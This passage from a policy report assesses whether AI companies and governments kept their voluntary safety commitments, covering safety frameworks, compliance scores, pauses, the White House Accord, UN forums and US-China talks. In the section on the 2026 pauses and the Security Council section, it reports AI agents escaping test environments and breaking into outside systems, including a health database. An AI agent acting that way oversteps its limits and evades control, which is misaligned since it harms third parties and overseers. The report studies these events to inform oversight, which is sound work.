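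The missing thresholds are less clearly a breach, since the Seoul signatories allowed themselves to define thresholds by estimates of risk or by other factors. Cohere's framework, for example, is mainly about harms such as malicious software, child sexual exploitation and discrimination. Those are serious, but they are not the catastrophic risks that governments discussed at Bletchley Park.

Even the better thresholds leave a lot to judgement. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives a novice "meaningful" help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Two honest testers could disagree about whether the same results show meaningful help. xAI relied more on numerical benchmarks, which are easier to check but may measure the wrong thing.

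*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against a stricter standard than the Seoul text. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The study also found the commitments so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept them, which is a more serious problem than a low score.

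METR proposed such policies in 2023, so it has some stake in their success. It says that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it.

### Scoring what companies do

The most careful compliance study examines eight voluntary commitments that the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make in 2023. Apple joined in 2024. The Seoul signatories later repeated nearly all of these commitments as "current best practices", so the study also covers part of what they agreed to.

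*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no tests, using the White House's own words. The researchers searched for public evidence that each company had passed each test by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and test and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

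The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed a year after the first group.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could use to run it. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% can be right. There were three tests and no company passed all of them, so the five companies that scored above zero passed at most ten of 48 tests, or 21%.

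The high scores also need careful reading. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that make neither passed automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. Every company passed the test on reporting what its models can do, but companies also have a commercial reason to report this.

Far fewer companies shared information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic did, through their agreements with the American AI safety institute. The Bletchley testing plan also started slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that three of four leading developers had not yet given Britain's institute the early access they had agreed to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The joint tests of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came later that year.

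The White House pledge may not be the reason companies did what they promised. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices already fitted the commitments. If so, the scores mostly reflect how easy the promises were for each company to keep.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is broader and more severe. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. One of the experts, Robert Trager, had doubted in 2023 that voluntary regulation would be enough. Anthropic came first with a C-plus, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed.

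The index only partly measures whether companies kept their promises, so a company can reasonably say that a low grade does not mean it broke one. Reviewers graded companies against the experts' idea of good practice, with no fixed weights, and some indicators cover things that no company had promised. One is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call, organised by the Institute, to prohibit superintelligence.

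Nearly all the companies lacked a truly independent review of their safety tests. None had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people do harm, which is the most direct way to check a threshold like OpenAI's. OpenAI told the Institute that outside testing had finished only "after some period of broad internal use" of the model.

### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

In 2023 the G7 countries promised to develop ways of monitoring whether companies followed the G7 code of conduct. The result was the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD launched in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident handling, and the OECD publishes the answers in full.

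This improves on a bare pledge because readers can compare companies' answers to the same questions. But companies choose whether to answer, and they describe their own conduct. Of the nine companies in the Institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed substantive reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral, all based in G7 countries, filed nothing. The other three are Chinese, and China is not in the G7.

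The table brings these records together. Wang and colleagues did not score the last five companies.

| Company | Seoul Commitments | Hiroshima report | Wang and colleagues, 2024 practice | Future of Life Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, framework published | Filed | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed, framework published | Filed | 83% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | Signed, framework published | Filed | 77% | C |
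| Meta | Signed, framework published | Not filed | 67% | D+ |
| xAI | Signed, framework published | Not filed | | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed, no framework | Outside the G7 | | D− |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | Not filed | | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | Outside the G7 | | D− |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Outside the G7 | | F |

The same three companies lead in every column. Signing alone is weak evidence about a company, since Mistral signed in Seoul but scored below Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign.

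### What outsiders cannot see

All these studies rely on what companies choose to publish. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they could not find evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would score the same as one with none. They argue that companies could usually disclose something without weakening their defences. For each test of weight security, at least one company had published enough to pass, which supports their argument.

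The opposite error is also possible, because the Institute had to assume that official reports were truthful and could not check most company claims. Five of the nine companies answered its survey.

The most important promise companies made at Seoul is the hardest to check. If a company had quietly abandoned a dangerous model in 2025, it would have kept that promise without outsiders knowing. Outsiders also would not know if a company had found that a model crossed a threshold and then decided that the threshold was badly worded. An outside auditor with access to test results could tell these cases apart, but a reader of published frameworks cannot.

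Most testing still happens inside the companies, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). Anthropic warned that month that tests based on single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real use. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request at first but comply after a user rephrases it several times. A company could therefore report its results honestly and still be wrong about whether its model is below the threshold.

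### Retreats from the promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy it will consider a pause, but the decision depends partly on its competitors' position. The change mattered more than it would have at most companies, because others had modeled their policies on Anthropic's.

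The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. OpenAI's framework, for instance, lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' actions. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative.

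The companies reason as Norland does in the race model, and their argument has some merit. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the public may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how others behave.

Whether the change broke the Seoul Commitments is debatable. Anthropic can point out that the signatories allowed their approaches to evolve, and that it published the new version. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks had no exception for rivals. A company that adds one to its policy has announced that it might build a model it promised not to build, even if it has not yet done so. This stricter reading seems closer to what governments thought they were getting in Seoul, since a promise to stop that lapses whenever a competitor continues will rarely apply in an industry with several close competitors.

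Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they support having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. Each said that several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. Nobody has defined what would trigger such a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

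### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, and both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its September publication *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted its outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

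In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned public release because of safety concerns.

These were costly decisions by companies in close competition, and they show that a developer can stop when it wants to. But the companies publicly explained them by citing the incidents and their own safeguards, and none seems to have credited the Seoul Commitments or any other international pledge. Staff may have had a pledge in mind without mentioning it, so this is not conclusive. Still, a company accused of losing control of its agents would have had good reason to say it was honouring a promise to governments.

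In Seoul, companies promised to find dangers through testing and hold a model back before anyone was harmed, but in 2026 they paused after their agents had reached outside systems. Having written frameworks may have helped them decide quickly, but OpenAI and Anthropic both had theirs before the Seoul Commitments.

In June, within days of the release of Anthropic's new model Fable 5, the American Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used its powers over exports, which do not depend on a company's promises.

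### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and the SpaceX-owned xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. All six had already joined the Seoul Commitments, though Nvidia did so some time after the summit. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

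The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

1. Controls during training and deployment track whether models behave as intended on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes problems.
3. Outside auditors assess the controls independently.
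4. An independent committee of the board reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

The last two layers go beyond the Seoul commitments, in which the companies agreed only to explain whether outsiders were involved. Neither law firm's summary includes a threshold for intolerable risk or a promise to withhold a model. If an auditor found that a company's monitoring caught nine out of ten attempts by an AI agent to enter an outside network, the auditor could report the figure and the board could order improvements, but the six companies did not agree on a maximum failure rate.

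The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding". It initially had no timetable, but officials and companies agreed on deadlines on 3 December, according to a White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance by 31 January.

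The dates make it possible to tell when a company has missed a deadline, as with the Paris one. Their order is odd, though, because companies may hire auditors a month before they have the standards that the auditors are supposed to check. The standards are also internal, so each of the six companies may write a different one.

Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the plan for outside assessment and asks who will audit the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably benefit from stricter rules for auditors. Her question is still fair, because a company that picks and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one unless someone else decides who is qualified.

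American law may give these promises more force than the Accord does. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer regulator, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives. The Commission could treat a broken safety promise as deception, though it isn't clear whether the investigation covers such promises. The White House was also considering giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

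### Spending and the case for voluntary rules

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment. That was 77% more than the $410 billion of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, which used figures the Financial Times compiled after the first quarter's results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans further. At about $2 billion a day, the four companies spend more in two hours than the £100 million that Britain put into its AI taskforce in 2023.

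These companies, counting Google for Alphabet, all signed in Seoul and published frameworks. A pause would put their spending at risk, so a company that has committed $200 billion to equipment for a year has a strong reason to conclude that its newest model is below the threshold. The spending is not evidence of a broken promise, because the companies never promised to spend less, and data centres also run email, shops and ordinary cloud services.

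The companies have a serious case for voluntary rules, mainly that the science changes too quickly for fixed requirements. The Seoul signatories gave the same reason for saying their approaches might evolve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argues that conventional risk management may not be adequate for some extreme risks, and that frontier frameworks exist to manage those risks.

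Another argument is that developers can find problems during training, when they can still fix them, while outsiders usually get involved later. Companies that operate in many countries can also follow one voluntary standard everywhere, whatever the local law. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended the layers of auditing in the White House Accord as a way to build public confidence that the technology works as intended.

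Voluntary rules have also given lawmakers a model, and several jurisdictions now require large developers to publish frameworks much like the ones companies wrote for themselves. This may turn out to be the most useful result of the Seoul Commitments, but it supports voluntary rules only as a first stage. Yoshua Bengio made the same point in 2024, when he welcomed the Commitments but said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany them, according to Tech Monitor.

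The changing science is a strong reason to let companies choose how they test a model, but a weaker reason to let them choose who sees the results. A company could replace its tests every month and still show each set of results to an independent auditor. The need for flexibility also doesn't explain why Meta and xAI filed no Hiroshima report, since the report's questions let companies describe whatever methods they use.

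Companies no longer defend self-regulation alone. Business Standard reports that they have called for independent assessment and more government oversight to set common standards. A common rule would let each company be careful without falling behind less careful rivals, at least within one country. The companies' condition for a pause is harder to meet because it requires the United States and China to verify each other's restraint, which they can't arrange themselves.

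## Have the declarations constrained governments that compete over AI?

Leading AI companies say they would pause only if American and Chinese developers stopped together, which would require an agreement between the two governments. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration and neither has broken it, but its wording makes it almost impossible to break. A better test of whether it constrained them is to compare what each government was already doing in November 2023 with what it did afterwards, and to examine the reasons each gave.

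### The United States

President Joe Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, so the summit cannot have caused it. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the government on the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of its safety tests.

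Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days later he signed another, which described existing AI policies as barriers to American innovation. He did not have to withdraw from the Bletchley Declaration, because it did not oblige governments to collect test results, and leaving it in place required nothing of his government. Robert Trager pointed out in 2023 that Biden's order had more force than the Declaration, but the order lasted less than 15 months.

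In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the voluntary scheme for early access to new models. It sets up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models" and expressly rules out compulsory licensing. Tanner and colleagues note that the order doesn't directly mention testing. An agency could therefore receive a model a month early with no instructions about what to look for. Companies can also decline to provide a model under the order, whereas Biden required them to share their test results.

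The Trump administration is nonetheless willing to use compulsion. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. An emergency order leaves all the discretion with the government that issues it, but companies, courts and other countries can cite a rule with a stated threshold against the government that made it. This difference may explain how the administration could block a model in June and still oppose international rules.

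Trump told the UN in September that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). He has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### China

Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in Beijing on 18 October 2023, two weeks before Bletchley. In it, China called for AI to remain under human control, for tests based on the level of risk, and for a larger voice for developing countries. It also wanted talks at the UN about an international AI institution, and objected to exclusive groups.

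Chinese policy has since followed that initiative much more closely than the Bletchley Declaration. When a Chinese standards committee published a national AI safety framework in September 2024, it presented the framework as a way to carry out Xi's initiative.

China's domestic rules also predate the summit. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for what it produces, and services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment. These rules are binding and stricter than anything in American federal law. But officials largely check chatbots for illegal and politically sensitive content, and a model could pass those checks while still giving useful help with a pathogen.

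Some evidence suggests that Bletchley influenced China through its scientific report. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe said the report's risk categories (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law, and that officials use them to decide what to track. China had nominated an adviser to the report, so its officials knew the work. The effect is real but limited, because a regulator can adopt "malfunction" as a category and decide for itself what belongs in it. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers will take catastrophic risk seriously before they see evidence of human-level AI.

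China put its main diplomatic effort into the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Xi promoted it at that year's summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies, after the United States skipped the leaders' meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai.

The Bletchley Declaration also has 29 countries today, but they include most of the large Western economies, while the new organisation has none. Participants in the July meeting noted that few high-level figures had signed and that most members were large emerging economies, with few from Africa. They described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They were speaking at a forum run by American and European researchers, who might be expected to doubt a Chinese project, but the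 shortage of African members is a serious weakness in a body that China presents as a way to close the gap between rich and poor countries.

The participants thought China had given more practical help by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A university in a poor country can download such a model without waiting for its government to sign an agreement.

### The British bill that never came

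Britain had staked more of its reputation on Bletchley than any other country. The Labour Party, which defeated Rishi Sunak's government in July 2024, had promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. But in its first legislative programme, which the King read out that month, the new government said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation.

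No frontier AI bill followed in the UK. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to align with the Trump administration. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 lists no such bill. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI law and a single regulator.

The delay to the bill broke a promise to British voters but no commitment made at Bletchley Park. Britain had promised there to be ready to test the next generation of models, and it was. The Declaration offers campaigners for a bill little help. Its one sentence on what "countries should" do recommends considering a pro-innovation approach, and a minister could quote it in defence of the delay.

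Ministers also had another reason to hesitate. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most other leading developers are American, and a company that disliked a British rule could release its model later in Britain than elsewhere. A law covering several large markets would reduce that risk. The governments that met at Bletchley Park agreed to write their own policies instead of working towards such a law.

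### South Korea and India

South Korea has done more than most governments. It joined the Bletchley testing plan, hosted the second summit and, in December 2024, passed an AI Basic Act that took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce the models' risks, though the government suspended fines for at least the first year. Korean lawmakers were working on versions of the law before Bletchley, so the summits affected its details and timing at most.

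The Korean government also wants Korea to be a leading AI power. In November 2025 President Lee Jae-myung asked parliament for 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in the 2026 budget, three times as much as the year before. That is about a thirtieth of the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to invest in 2026, according to Fortune, although Amazon's figure also covers warehouses. To compete with so much less money, Korea needs foreign partners whatever it thinks about safety.

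South Korean diplomacy has combined AI regulation with industrial promotion. The Korea Times' *Senior S. Korean, US diplomats discuss AI cooperation, strategic investment* reports that Kim Jina, a vice foreign minister, met an American official in San Francisco and both explained the aims of the AI Basic Act and promoted Korean plans for semiconductors, data centres and robots.

India has kept its options open in a different way. It signed an American-sponsored declaration on technology and growth in San Francisco, alongside South Korea and Britain. In November it also voted with China and Brazil for a Russian resolution on AI that 57 countries opposed, according to the Russian regional news site 72news.ru. India needs American chips and wants to speak for developing countries, and nothing it signed at Bletchley Park or wrote for the New Delhi summit forces it to choose between the two.

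### Decisions that governments credited to a summit

Governments have sometimes cited a declaration as their reason for acting. The clearest case is from April 2024, when Britain and the United States agreed that their AI safety institutes would share information and test models together. They presented the agreement as upholding the commitments made at Bletchley Park. The institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year.

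The two countries' joint testing of commercial AI models is probably the best evidence that a government acted because of Bletchley. They are close allies and might have cooperated anyway, but this kind of testing was new, and the summit gave officials a promise to cite when they asked for staff and access.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which President Yoon Suk Yeol promised at the Seoul summit, is another example. It opened that November, and the science ministry linked it to the summit. A host's promise like this has more force than a sentence in a declaration shared by 28 governments, because the host makes it in front of the people who will ask about it later.

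California's frontier AI law also draws on the scientific report that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, among other sources, although California signed nothing there.

In all these cases governments added a laboratory, an agreement or a list of risks to track. None of the decisions stopped a company from releasing a model or made a government give up an advantage over a rival. Testing costs little by the standards of the industry, and it helps a government learn what its own companies and their competitors can do. A government that wanted to win an AI race would have good reasons to build a testing institute, so the institutes are weak evidence that the summits restrained anyone.

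### Pax Silica and access to American technology

While China was gathering signatures in Shanghai, the United States was building its own group, Pax Silica. The State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Its founding declaration is non-binding, like Bletchley's. At its second summit, in June 2026, ten new partners brought the total to 24, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, where ASML is based. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement.

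El Salvador also joined Pax Silica in June, less than two weeks before its UN ambassador, Egriselda López, co-chaired the Dialogue in Geneva. Joining both was consistent, because Pax Silica deals with supply chains and growth and doesn't set safety standards. But the Dialogue gives a small country a place on the speakers' list, while Pax Silica offers it a relationship with the government that controls access to the best chips and models.

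Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they could still use American frontier models after the government's hold on Fable 5. Several participants in their meeting could not see what else Pax Silica offered, since it had published no framework or roadmap. The State Department planned three awards of between $1 million and $50 million each, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports.

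At a later meeting in San Francisco, ten of the participants signed a declaration that calls for protecting sensitive technologies and promoting growth led by "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Korea Times lists the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and India among the signatories. All six had also signed the Bletchley Declaration, which called for safety as well as growth.

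Some participants in the July meeting feared that Pax Silica and the Chinese organisation would together make AI governance look like a choice between two camps. Governments such as India's have avoided that choice so far. The greater danger for the UN process may be that the United States and China offer chips or investment to governments that attend their own meetings, so ministers send their best officials there instead.

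### The Security Council takes up loss of control

The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which neither the General Assembly nor any AI summit can do. It has 15 members, and China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto its resolutions.

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), this was the first Council meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI was making expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry more widely available, and that the subject therefore fell within the Council's responsibility for peace and security.

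Events had strengthened the French case. As the General Assembly's session opened, the UN's scientific Panel published a brief on how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day the Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

The United States and China still took opposite positions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said talks between countries must not "drift toward global governance". Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, CNews reports, and accused some major powers of trying to preserve their lead through monopoly.

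As long as the United States is ready to veto binding rules, China can call for them without having to accept any limit on its own developers. Only a draft resolution with specific duties, such as letting foreign inspectors see test results, would show which limits China is willing to accept.

Russia had made a similar move at a Council debate a year earlier. UNIAN's *США и Россия резко отреагировали на планы ООН* reports that Russia's representative opposed any limits on AI set by the Council but welcomed broader UN regulation decided elsewhere. The Council is the UN body whose rules would be binding, so in practice Russia was asking for regulation from bodies that could not enforce it.

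In the General Assembly's annual debate that month, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Governments now treat AI as a major subject at the UN, but the Council meeting shows that this attention changes little when a permanent member objects.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington two days after the Council met. The White House announced that the countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and would also create a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council published almost the same sentences but used "AI" throughout instead of "Super Intelligence", according to the texts in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

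Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led a first round of AI talks in September. The two governments then set the next round for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

A channel for reporting AI incidents could be useful even between rivals. Suppose a Norland company's AI agent escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital's computers in Sudland. Sudland's investigators trace the attack to Norland and may conclude that its army is responsible. If Norland calls within the hour, identifies the agent and explains how to block it, Sudland can restore the computers and has less reason to strike back. Both governments gain from such a call, so neither needs the threat of a penalty to make one.

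The American announcement of a communication channel with China for AI incidents left out details that the channel needs. It gave no starting date and did not define which incidents would justify a message or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. His colleague Melanie Sisson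 distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The distinction matters because a government has little reason to report an attack it ordered.

Some Chinese hopes went further. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* carries a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, that proposed a common scale for grading risks and rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a side that fails to do so. A reporting deadline with consequences for missing it would be more demanding than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but neither government has published such a commitment.

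Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. China had stayed out of the testing plan at Bletchley Park, so even a modest exchange would fill a gap the summits left.

The table compares this channel with the larger forums.

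| Forum | Who takes part | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members | Civilian AI | Cannot make rules or monitor them |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | Threats to peace and security | Cannot act if the United States, China or Russia objects |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none Western | Cooperation and help with AI capacity | Has no American developers within its members' borders |
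| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Supply chains and growth | Non-binding, and not designed for safety |
| US-China dialogue | Two governments | Risks, benefits and incidents | Leaves out every other country that AI might harm |

The United States and China can do some things together that all 193 UN members cannot. They have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development. They can also exchange secrets that neither would share with the whole UN, and no resolution prevents them from discussing military uses of AI. Participants at the July meeting doubted that the General Assembly would produce much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific issues.

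But the United States and China would be making arrangements only for themselves. The agent that reached Australia's health database belonged to an American company, and a hotline between the two governments would not have warned Australia. A universal forum could give every government the same right to a warning, although the UN Dialogue does not yet have a system for this.

An incident channel could even make governments more willing to race. In the race between Norland and Sudland, a country that skips its safety tests gains 4 points and causes 3 points of harm to itself and 3 to its rival. Suppose an incident channel cuts each of those harms to 2 because the two governments stop runaway systems faster. If both race, each now gains 4 and suffers 4, so they are no worse off than if both had held back. The race is safer, but the two countries no longer share a reason to end it, even though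 each still causes 2 points of harm to Ostland, which builds no AI.

The United States and China have continued to compete over AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said keeping American companies ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

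China is also spending heavily, though much less than the United States. Alibaba pledged in February 2025 to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years, and has since signalled that it will spend more. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that China remains close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes talks harder. He thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. If he is right, the two countries will warn each other about accidents but won't verify a pause, as the companies want them to do.

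### Weapons, and decisions that only look human

Military AI is the largest gap in these efforts. The General Assembly excluded it from the Dialogue, and the Bletchley Declaration does not mention armed forces. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will hit or when.

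The treaty's members extended the talks on autonomous weapons for two years and gave them a firmer task. A group of government experts will now "elaborate" an international instrument by 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had already agreed on some elements of a text before the conference. Several reports in November 2026, including Vzglyad's *ООН отложила переговоры о регулировании боевых роботов с ИИ до 2028 года* (2026), gave the mistaken impression that the UN had shelved the talks until 2028.

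The outcome still fell well short of what most governments wanted. Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner, quotes the machine learning researcher Max Tegmark complaining that states had agreed just to talk "for the 14th year".

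Campaigners blamed Russia most. The Russian newspaper Vzglyad relayed a Politico report that Russia had blocked formal negotiations by refusing to admit observers. EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel had also opposed binding rules. All six signed the Bletchley Declaration, which calls for human-centric AI. Of the seven countries that proposed negotiations, Brazil, Ireland and New Zealand signed the declaration, while Austria, Belgium, Mexico and Panama did not. A government's signature is therefore a poor guide to its position on AI weapons, and whether it makes or needs such weapons is a better one.

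Armies are using AI in weapons without waiting for the experts. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine use AI to steer themselves over the last 500 metres to a target. It also cites a UN report that drone strikes caused more than 80% of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. That figure includes drones that a person flies throughout, so it does not show how many casualties autonomous drones caused. Public information often does not show how much control a person had over a particular attack.

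Some military AI may fall outside both the expert talks on autonomous weapons and the UN Dialogue. Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and that the Pentagon used tools including Anthropic's Claude in the war against Iran. Software that recommends a target to an officer is not an autonomous weapon if the officer makes the decision, so the weapons experts may leave it out. The UN Dialogue can't discuss it because it is military.

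American policy has moved towards fewer limits on military AI. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. It also ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A company that doesn't want its model used for targeting may therefore lose its government contracts, whatever it has promised the public.

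The two largest military powers have reached one understanding on military AI. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under the narrower version, an autonomous drone could still attack a single vehicle without anyone's approval.

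VOA reports that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked that AI always remain under human control, but it doesn't mention military decisions. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

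Even a written promise of human involvement could mean very little. Suppose software recommends 300 targets in a day and two officers, each working eight hours, must approve them. They have about three minutes for each target, including the time to check whether a building is a barracks or a school. A human would approve every strike, as Trump and Xi are said to have agreed, but in practice the software would choose nearly all the targets. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make.

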